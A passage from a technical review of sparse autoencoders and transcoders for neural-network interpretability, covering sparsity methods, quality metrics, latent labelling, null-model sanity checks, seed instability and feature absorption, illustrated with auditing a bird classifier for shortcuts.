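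O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder made of one weighted sum and one simple nonlinearity cannot recover every combination of features when two or more can be on at once and the layer has fewer neurons than features. They call this shortfall, relative to what a search for the best feature strengths could recover, the amortisation gap. One remedy is to keep the trained atoms and run that search for each input. Another is to use an encoder with more layers. O'Neill and colleagues found that such encoders recovered the right strengths much better in artificial data, with little extra computation, and gave more interpretable latents on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

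Bricken and colleagues preferred a weak encoder, however, because they worried that a powerful search might recover features that the model itself can't access. The model's layers also consist of weighted sums and simple nonlinearities, so its output may be unable to depend on a feature that only an elaborate search can find. That seems a fair reason not to trust every feature a search finds, but it doesn't justify the halved reading in the bird example, where the score uses the full amount.

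### Ways of enforcing sparsity

The L1 penalty also pushes activations below the values that would best rebuild the input, an effect researchers call shrinkage. Suppose only webbed feet are present, at strength 1, and latent 1 has the right atom. If the latent's activation is f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, training therefore favours an activation of 0.9, although 1 would rebuild the input exactly.

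Interference causes a further problem, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a toy example. An encoder's result for a latent may be, say, 1 when its feature is present and 0.2 when it is absent. A ReLU lets both values through, so the latent fires even when the feature is absent. Lowering the constant by 0.2 removes the false activation but also reduces the true one to 0.8. A JumpReLU instead sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged, so a threshold of 0.3 removes the false activation and keeps the true one at 1.

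| Method | Latents that stay on | What it fixes | Remaining drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | All with a positive result | Keeps most latents off | Shrinkage, weak false activations |
| Gated | Those that pass a separate on/off calculation | Shrinkage, because the penalty applies only to the on/off part | Up to 50% more computing in training |
| TopK | The k largest for each input | Shrinkage, and k sets the number directly | The same number for simple and complex inputs |
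| BatchTopK | The largest across a batch, k per input on average | Lets the number vary between inputs | Needs a fixed threshold after training |
| JumpReLU | Those above a threshold learned for each latent | Shrinkage and weak false activations | Researchers have to tune the penalty to get a given number |

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced the gated version in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. In typical settings, it needed half as many active latents as the L1 version to reconstruct activations about equally well. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used TopK, an older idea, and dropped the L1 penalty.

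Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the rule so that the number of active latents per input only has to average k over a batch. Their autoencoder used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Many of the inputs that used very few were start-of-text markers, which carry little information.

JumpReLU autoencoders are trained with a penalty on the number of active latents instead of the size of their activations. That number changes in jumps, so a small change in the threshold usually doesn't change the loss on a given input, which leaves no gradient for training the threshold. The loss averaged over many inputs changes smoothly, and *Jumping Ahead* shows how to estimate its gradient from the inputs that fall close to the threshold.

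No method is best in every case. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK and better than the gated version. On GPT-2, BatchTopK did better than both TopK and JumpReLU. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK again had the lowest reconstruction error, but the sparsest setting was the only one where it disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did.

The gain in accuracy is clearer than any gain in interpretability. Raters who didn't know which autoencoder the latents came from found gated and L1 latents about equally interpretable. However, Gao and colleagues found that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations than ReLU latents, which should make them easier to name.

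Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that if the number of active latents is too low, the autoencoder mixes correlated features into one latent. This is a serious problem when the goal is to separate waterbird features from water features.

### Measures of quality

Papers usually report three figures for a trained autoencoder:

- **Active latents**, or L0, is the average number of latents that fire on an input.
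- **Explained variance** is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. If those averages are 1 and 4, the autoencoder explains 75% of the variance.
- **Dead latents** are those that never fire over a long stretch of data, often 10 million tokens.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) was the first of these projects to cover a large commercial model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

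Researchers have found ways to reduce the number of dead latents. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues set each latent's initial encoder weights equal to its atom and added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the reconstruction error. Up to 90% of their latents died without such measures, but only 7% were dead in a 16-million-latent autoencoder that they trained on GPT-4 with both.

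Explained variance measures only the size of the reconstruction error, but the model's output may depend on a small part of the activation that the reconstruction leaves out. Researchers therefore also replace the original activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. The usual score, loss recovered, compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting the whole activation to zero.

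The GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2% on that scale, but even a poor reconstruction can score well because the baseline, setting the activation to zero, severely damages the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues also report that GPT-4, when run with the reconstructed activations, predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

Perfect reconstruction would be little evidence that an autoencoder has learned useful features. With unlimited latents, it could have a separate dictionary atom for every possible activation and reconstruct each one by firing a single latent. Researchers would learn nothing from those latents about what the activations have in common.

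### What researchers have trained since 2024

After Claude 3 Sonnet, much of the work went into covering more layers and models. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a set of over 400 autoencoders with more than 30 million latents that covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, lists autoencoders for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, Llama 3.3 70B and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Anyone can use these dictionaries without training their own.

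Companies also use sparse dictionaries on their own models. According to *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic compared contrasting prompts to pick out groups of relevant latents in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

Recording activations from the largest models takes substantial engineering. In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire described how it does this for a model with a trillion parameters. Processing 3 billion tokens at 100 tokens per second would take about a year, so Goodfire adapted software built for serving models to many users at once. Training an autoencoder also takes less hardware than it used to. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a Goodfire researcher posting as chanind-goodfire reports fitting an autoencoder with 1,048,576 latents, as many as the smallest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, on a single GPU.

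### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes an activation but not the step that produced it. Each transformer block contains an MLP, a stage with its own neurons that processes every token separately. A researcher who trains one autoencoder on the MLP's input and another on its output must still work through all the neurons in between to see how the two sets of latents connect.

A transcoder is a sparse substitute for the MLP. The transcoders in Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) have the same parts as an autoencoder but are trained to produce the MLP's output from its input. The loss is the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, plus an L1 penalty. A latent's encoder weights therefore apply to the MLP's input, while its atom contributes to the reconstructed output. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M,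 Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from an autoencoder.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that cross-layer transcoders are trained jointly to predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs, whereas an ordinary transcoder imitates only one MLP. Researchers mainly use both kinds to trace an output back through several layers.

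### Averaging over a whole turn

Autoencoders for language models normally work token by token, so a 500-token reply with 100 active latents per token gives 50,000 activations to inspect. Many of these belong to latents for particular words or bits of syntax. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, instead averaged the model's activations over all the tokens in each turn of a conversation and trained an ordinary autoencoder on the averages.

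A property with strength 1 on every token of a 100-token turn keeps strength 1 in the average, while one with that strength on a single token drops to 0.01. Averaging therefore favours properties of the whole turn, such as topic or tone.

Der and colleagues trained their turn-averaged autoencoder on about 1.58 million turns processed by Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with 32,768 latents, of which 128 fire on an average turn. In one example, the assistant had replied that 95 was the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the correct answer is 88). The usual kind of autoencoder gave latents for digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged one gave a latent for incorrect answers to puzzles of this type. They chose this example by hand, but also ran a broader comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. It rated the turn-averaged latents better as a complete description of the turn 77% of the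 time. When asked to pick the right turn out of ten from the latents, it was correct 74% of the time with the turn-averaged latents and 95% with the usual ones, which often reveal specific words.

In an audit of inputs, the turn-averaged autoencoder's latents are a good place to start reading a long conversation, but they can't show which words mattered. On single tokens, this autoencoder's squared error is 1.8 times the squared size of the activation, which is worse than the score of 1 from an autoencoder that returned only zeros. A nested version trains some latents on averages and the full set on single tokens, and its errors are close to those of separate autoencoders trained on each.

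### Giving latents names

A newly trained latent has only an index number. To name it, researchers look at the inputs on which it fires most strongly and try to describe what those inputs have in common. With thousands or millions of latents, they use a language model to do this. Der and colleagues, for example, showed Claude the 25 strongest examples for each latent and asked it to describe the latent.

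The description is a hypothesis about when the latent fires, and it should be tested on other inputs. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Suppose a language model describes it as "the word stop", and a test text contains that word 1,000 times, including 50 in those two phrases. The description fits every case in which the latent fires, so its recall is 100%. But the latent fires in only 50 of the 1,000 cases that the description fits, so its precision is 5%.

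In 2023, Bills and colleagues proposed a scoring method in which a language model uses the label to predict the latent's activations, and the score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations. According to Gao and colleagues, the score depends too much on recall, so a label that is too broad, such as "the word stop", scores highly. They expect this problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, where latents are more specific. In the bird classifier, labeling a latent "trees" when it fires only on bare winter branches would make the shortcut look much broader than it is.

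Measuring precision takes a lot of compute, because a language model has to make predictions for a great deal of text on which the latent is inactive. Gao and colleagues therefore tested a kind of label that needs less compute, a list of short word patterns with wildcards. The patterns had 97% precision and 56% recall for one latent, but 6% precision and 5% recall for another. Word patterns can't express anything as abstract as sarcasm, so a low score may be due more to the labels than to the latent.

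Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well text matched a latent's proposed label, using about 1,000 activations for each of a few latents. For a latent they called "Golden Gate Bridge", nearly all the strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Weaker ones were on text that included other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. They picked latents with straightforward meanings, so the test doesn't measure how good a typical label is. They also found it hard to measure how reliably a latent activates on text that matches its label, so in an audit, an inactive latent doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

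The examples that activate a unit most strongly can make it look easier to interpret than it is. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested how easily units in Gemma 3 4B could be recognised from their examples. With only the strongest examples, single neurons did about as well as transcoder latents. With examples from the whole range of activations, the neurons did noticeably worse, a difference that would be missed by naming units from their strongest examples alone.

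### When the meaning changes with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues describe how examples from a single source can mislead. When they ran questions from Quora through BERT, the ones that most activated neuron 221 in its last layer were about the meaning of songs, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles. The top examples from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, while those from a collection of novels were about people taking objects out of bags and pockets.

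This neuron was not unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in top-ten lists for neurons and for random directions, drawn from four datasets, and in sets of ten random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced much of the illusion to the geometry of the activations. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so the points furthest along a given direction come from a different neighbourhood in each dataset. Sentences with nearby activations also tend to be similar, so the top ten sentences will often look alike whatever the direction represents.

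Latents offer some protection against misleading top examples because they are inactive on most inputs. If a supposed song-title latent never fires on Wikipedia, it has no top examples there to misinterpret. This protection fails when two concepts consistently appear together in the dataset. In the strict version of Waterbirds, every training photograph of a waterbird has water in it, so a latent's top examples would look the same whether it responded to the bird or to the water. Its label would be a guess until someone tested it on a photograph of a waterbird away from water.

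### What makes a latent fire and what it does

Even a label that passes all these tests describes only when a latent fires. The latent's effect on the output depends on its atom and on the rest of the model. In the bird classifier, "overcast sky" might be an excellent label for a latent that fires on every grey sky and nothing else, even though the weather has no effect on the classifier's score. The latent for trees could have an equally good label, and it does lower the score.

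Looking only at a latent's effect on the output isn't enough either. An auditor might find two latents that raise the waterbird score by the same amount, one for webbed feet and one for open water. The auditor can tell that the first is a legitimate cue and the second a shortcut only by looking at the inputs that activate them.

A latent's encoder weights and its atom can point in different directions. In the earlier example of a noisy probe, weights along (−1, 1) were best for detecting the concept, but the concept moved the activation along (0, 1). A latent for that concept would need encoder weights along (−1, 1) and an atom along (0, 1). To measure reliance, an auditor should change the activation along the atom, because changing it along the encoder weights would repeat the mistake of using a probe's weights.

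The weights can also help name latents. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each token in GPT-2's vocabulary would directly activate a transcoder latent in the first layer. The top tokens for one latent included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. This method doesn't require running any text through the model, but it misses whatever depends on context. *VASAE* (2026) anchors the atoms to words in the vocabulary, so the directions come with names. These names describe directions in the activations, so someone still has to check which inputs make the latents fire.

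Bricken and colleagues ask for an explanation of both what activates a latent and how it affects the model's output, and for the two to agree. If a latent fires on water and raises the waterbird score, the auditor has a plausible shortcut to test. If it fires on water and raises the landbird score, either the latent's label is wrong or the classifier is doing something the auditor hasn't understood.

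## Whether the recovered features are real

A latent can have a convincing label and still be a by-product of the autoencoder's training. Researchers who ask whether latents are real may be asking whether the dictionary's atoms match the model's own features, whether the dictionary beats a null model (a comparison case built to contain nothing worth finding), or whether changing a latent changes the output in the way its label suggests. A dictionary can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

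### Recovering features that are already known

Nobody has a list of a real model's features to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them, at varying strengths, to produce each activation. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, and looked for the learned direction closest to each true one.

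In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features appeared about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. Each of the four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size) recovered 7% to 9%.

Both figures can be correct because explained variance depends more on features that appear often. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances. A dictionary that learned only those features would explain much of the variance, and its other latents could approximate part of the rest. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

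Frequency is not the whole explanation, though. When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. To see how this can happen, suppose a layer represents water along (1, 0) and fur along (0, 1), and a dictionary has the atoms (0.707, 0.707), (0.707, −0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707). Water alone is 0.707 times the first atom plus 0.707 times the second. Fur alone is 0.707 times the first plus 0.707 times the third. The dictionary also reconstructs every mixture of water and fur exactly, using at most two atoms, so it explains 100% of the variance. Yet no atom has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either feature, and the first atom's latent fires whenever there is water or fur.

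TopK recovered 99.9% of the equally common features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its strict limit on the number of active latents per input. TopK also performed best on a benchmark with correlated features, but it had no such advantage on activations from a real model.

For an audit, the bias towards common features matters more than the average. A background that appears in half the training photographs has a good chance of getting its own atom, but a drain that appears in one X-ray in a thousand is much less likely to get one, even if the classifier relies on it completely whenever it is there.

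### Dictionaries that disagree

If atoms matched the model's own features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the seed, which sets the initial random weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its atom both matched those of the same latent in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. On Pythia-160M, two autoencoders with about 33,000 latents shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two with 131,000 latents shared 30%.

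Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these latents had labels that predicted their firing well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its nearest counterpart under another seed fired on fragments of words. An auditor who trains only one autoencoder may therefore miss an interpretable shortcut because of the seed.

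How much training runs disagree depends heavily on the settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M with three seeds and called a latent stable if both other runs had a close match. The share of stable latents was 64% with 64 active latents, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. The layer has only 512 neurons, so a description with 256 active latents is hardly sparse, and most latents in those autoencoders rarely fired. Even among the latents that fired more often, only about 16% were stable.

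Lim and colleagues also found that statistics from a single run can help predict which latents are stable. A classifier using six of these statistics ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close an atom lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Atoms in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

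Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best answer to the seed problem in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear. The average was about 75%. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable latents fire less often. The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial things such as word fragments and punctuation.

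Individual unstable atoms changed from seed to seed, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so they were not simply noise. Similarly, in the water and fur example, the dictionary's three atoms cover the same plane as the two feature directions without matching either of them. In such a region, an auditor can reasonably ask whether the output depends on the plane, but shouldn't give much weight to the particular axes found in one run.

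The recovered features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some latents improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, which means they carried information it had missed. Others duplicated information it already had. They also trained a second autoencoder on the atoms of the first and found that many atoms split into interpretable parts. An atom for Einstein, for example, split into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries were therefore more complete, but many of their atoms could still be divided.

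### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on real activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained ordinary autoencoders and versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. If the usual scores detect learned features, these versions should do far worse.

The table shows their results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best latent for a concept, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing test copies latents from one word to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris. The editing score is high if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

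| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Atoms kept within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of random directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Labels also barely distinguished the fully trained autoencoder from the one with nearly random atoms. A language model that used a latent's label to predict where the latent fired was right 90% of the time for the first and 88% for the second.

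These results cast doubt on the scores, but the atoms may be less random than "nearly random" suggests. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a direction it has learned, so it may have learned a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction to 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.691, probing to 0.637 and editing to 0.681. The editing score is also hard to interpret, because it averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, so random atoms, at 0.554, did little better than no edit.

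Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better than the random versions on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as a rejection of the dictionaries themselves. They recommend training the random versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each score.

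### Transformers with random weights

Another null model randomises the network being explained instead of the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, trained TopK autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model label the latents and test the labels.

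In many settings, particularly in the larger models, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained network. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred, so nothing in the input was consistent. The scores then fell to around chance.

A good average label score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned. The latents may still be meaningful, even in a random network. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations, so a latent that fires on that word can be correctly labelled with it. An audit of that network would correctly link the input to the latent, but the network would not have learned to use the latent.

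Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks in how many distinct tokens each latent responded to. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features, while in random networks they still mostly responded to one or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess-playing models in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

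### False discoveries among thousands of latents

If an auditor tested each of 32,000 latents for an association with the label, using a test with a 5% false positive rate, about 1,600 would appear associated with it even if none were. Large dictionaries make it easy to find a latent that seems to track any given concept, which may partly explain why random dictionaries do so well in probing tests.

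In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) addressed this with knockoffs, a statistical method. For each latent, the method generates a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but carries no extra information about the label. A classifier then learns to predict the label from both the real latents and the copies. Each latent's score W is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight.

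For a latent with no connection to the label, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have got above t by luck. The method picks the lowest threshold t at which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1,

which aims to keep the average share of false discoveries to 10%.

Enkhbayar applied this to film reviews labelled positive or negative, using the 512 most active of 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia-70M. Of these, 129 passed the threshold of 0.158. The formula means that at most 11 can have scored below −0.158.

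The paper's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious goes too far. The classifier's penalty on weights tends to keep one of several latents that carry the same information and drop the rest, so a useful latent can easily fail the test. The 10% guarantee also assumes that the copies have the same distribution as the latents, but Enkhbayar drew the copies from a bell curve, whereas latents are zero on most inputs. And the method tests whether a latent is associated with the review's label, not whether the model uses it, so it can shorten the list of latents to test by ablation but can't replace the ablations.

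### Atoms that match a feature and never fire

A match between an atom and a feature doesn't guarantee that the latent fires when the feature is present, because that depends on the encoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026), an audit, uses a toy model that stores 22 features in eight neurons as its test case. Bal trained two TopK autoencoders on it, a good one with four active latents and a deliberately poor one with 13. A feature counted as recovered if an atom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign.

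The good dictionary recovered all 22 features by this standard. For two of them, the matching latent did not fire on any of 500 samples containing the feature, even though the cosine similarities were 0.9997 and 0.9998. In the poor dictionary, 3 of 18 recovered features had silent latents. (The paper's headline figure of 77% comes from an earlier run and mostly counts matches below the 0.90 standard.)

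The toy model had stored some features as opposites, like the pair at +1 and −1 in a single neuron from the discussion of superposition. An atom at +1 matches both perfectly if we ignore the sign. But when the feature at −1 is on, the encoder computes a negative value for that latent, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The silent atoms in Bal's good dictionary pointed exactly opposite to the features they were matched with. Checking the sign would have revealed this, and another atom with a slightly less exact match may have been representing the feature.

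For the latents that did fire, Bal set each to zero and divided the drop in its own feature's output by the average change in the others. A high ratio means that the latent affects its feature and little else. The correlation between cosine similarity and the logarithm of this ratio was 0.859 in the good dictionary and 0.471 in the poor one. Cosine similarity was therefore a worse guide to causal effect in the poor dictionary, where checking was most needed. The correlations come from 21 and 18 matches in one training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

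Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published GPT-2 autoencoder, with a looser standard of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a matching atom, and one of those atoms never fired. That is too few to estimate a rate for real models.

### Latents that drop out

A latent can also fire on one input but not on another with the same meaning. In a TopK autoencoder, only the k latents with the highest values fire, so whether one fires depends on the others. Suppose k = 2 and the encoder gives a photograph values of 1.0 for webbed feet, 0.31 for trees and 0.30 for sand. The latents for webbed feet and trees fire. If slightly brighter light raises the value for sand to 0.32, the latent for trees drops to zero, although the trees are as visible as before.

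Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased sentences and checked whether the latents that fired on the original still fired. On GPT-2, latents that fire on at least half of all inputs nearly always fired again. Rare latents, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, fired again 65% of the time with 32 active latents, but only 50% of the time with 128. Dictionary size made little difference.

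Allowing more latents to fire makes them less dependable because their values are closer together further down the ranking. With 128 active latents, the last one admitted was within 0.01 of the first one excluded on 54% of inputs, compared with 10% when 32 could fire. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those furthest from it 0.6% of the time. Reconstruction error fell as k, the number of latents allowed to fire, rose, so choosing k by that measure would have made the rare latents less reliable.

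Some of these dropouts are legitimate, because a latent for a particular word should stop activating when a paraphrase removes that word. Huang and colleagues also tried adding a training term to keep the original sentence's latents ranked above their nearest competitors on the paraphrase. On new sentences, this raised the rate for rare latents in GPT-2 from 47% to 56% and barely worsened reconstruction. It helped slightly on Qwen2.5-1.5B and not at all on Gemma 2 9B.

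### What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary may have no atom for a feature. Suppose the bird classifier's dictionary has atoms for webbed feet, (1, 0), and overcast sky, (−0.5, 0.866), but none for trees. A photograph with only trees gives the activation (−0.5, −0.866). Its dot product with each of the two atoms is −0.5, so neither latent fires and the rebuilt activation is (0, 0). The waterbird score is −0.866 for the photograph but 0 for the reconstruction. The classifier's whole response to the trees is in the reconstruction error, so an auditor who looked only at latents would miss it.

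Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across autoencoders, so the error is not purely random noise. They argue that this half includes features that the dictionary has not yet learned. The other half seems to be different. Autoencoders trained on it reconstructed it less well and produced less interpretable latents than those trained on the first half, and in middle layers it barely shrank as dictionaries grew. Both halves affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

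Larger autoencoders also had trouble with mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary does not reliably capture what a smaller one misses. Published figures for this "dark matter" are hard to compare because, as Shi and colleagues point out, researchers use the term for several different quantities.

A silent latent does not show that the model ignores an input. The latent may point in the wrong direction, its activation may have fallen just below the cutoff, a more specific latent may have taken its place (absorption), or the dictionary may have no latent for the feature. To argue that a classifier ignores trees, an auditor would have to add and remove trees in photographs and find that the score does not change. It also helps to compare the score on the original activation with the score on the reconstruction, since a large difference means that the latents are missing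 something that affects the score.

### Why many researchers still use dictionaries

Most of the researchers who found these problems do not recommend giving up on dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose see a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activation space, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues suggest training dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, rather than looking for a single correct one.

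That defence works fairly well for positive findings. If a latent fires when someone adds water to a photograph, and deleting the latent's contribution removes most of the water's effect on the score, the auditor has good evidence that the classifier relies on water. It doesn't matter much whether another seed would have produced the same latent. The defence is much weaker for claims that a model does not use something, because supporting those claims requires a complete dictionary.

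Some of the problems also look fixable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary further. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. This method makes the results more repeatable, but it could discard a rare shortcut that only a few runs pick up.

Training an autoencoder on a narrower range of text may help with rare features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained only on clinical text had smaller reconstruction errors on that text than the general-purpose Gemma Scope autoencoders, and that less of the remaining error was linearly predictable. An auditor of a medical model could therefore do better with an autoencoder trained on medical records than with a much larger one trained on general web text.

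## Feature splitting, absorption and correlated inputs

Two concepts are entangled when nobody can read or change one without the other. An auditor who deletes a latent to test whether a model relies on water learns little if the latent also carries information about the bird. Entanglement can come from the data, as it does for bird and background in the strict version of Waterbirds. It can also come from the model, if the model represents both concepts along one direction, or from the sparse autoencoder, if it merges concepts that the model represents separately into one latent.

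### Finding the source of an entanglement

Suppose a waterbird moves the activation by (1, 0) and a water background moves it by (0, 1). The strict training photographs then produce only two activations, (1, 1) for waterbirds on water and (0, 0) for landbirds on land. A dictionary with the single atom (0.707, 0.707) rebuilds both exactly, so training doesn't push the dictionary to separate bird from background, even though the model represents them separately. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no unsupervised method based on reconstruction can, without further assumptions, reliably separate two features that always occur together.

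An auditor can locate the source with inputs that change one concept at a time:

1. Count the combinations in the data used to train the dictionary. If there are no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, the data entangle the concepts, and the auditor has to make the missing photographs.
2. Change only the bird, then only the background, and record how the activation moves. If both changes move it along the same line, the model has merged the concepts at this layer, and no dictionary for the layer can separate them.
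3. Run the autoencoder on the same photographs. If the activation moves in two different directions but a single latent responds to both changes, the dictionary has merged the concepts.
4. Retrain the autoencoder on activations from all four combinations. If bird and background now get separate latents, the missing combinations caused the merger. If they don't, the likely cause is the dictionary's size or its sparsity setting.

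The results will often be less clear than this. For example, the two directions may have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which would mean that the model's representations of the concepts overlap but are not merged. A merged latent is also not always a mistake. Shi and colleagues point out that a dictionary that merges correlated features describes the model correctly if the model merges them too.

Even when the data is balanced so that two inputs vary independently, an autoencoder may learn a latent for their combination. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls this feature composition, and gives the example of a latent for "red triangle" learned although colour and shape vary independently. A large dictionary that has separate latents for waterbirds and water could also add one for waterbirds on water. Deleting the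 water latent would then leave the representation of water in those photographs intact.

### Splitting and absorption as sets

Researchers used the terms "splitting" and "absorption" loosely at first. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines both by treating a concept as the set C of inputs it applies to, and a latent as the set θ of inputs it fires on.

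Splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent θ with several narrower ones, θ₁ to θᵣ, that together cover the same inputs and barely overlap:

θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ θ₂ ∪ … ∪ θᵣ, with θⱼ ∩ θₗ ≈ ∅ for any two of them.

Absorption needs a general concept, the parent, and a more specific one, the child, whose set lies inside the parent's. It occurs when the parent's latent fails to fire on part of the child's set:

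μ(C_child ∩ not θ_parent) > 0,

where μ is the share of the data.

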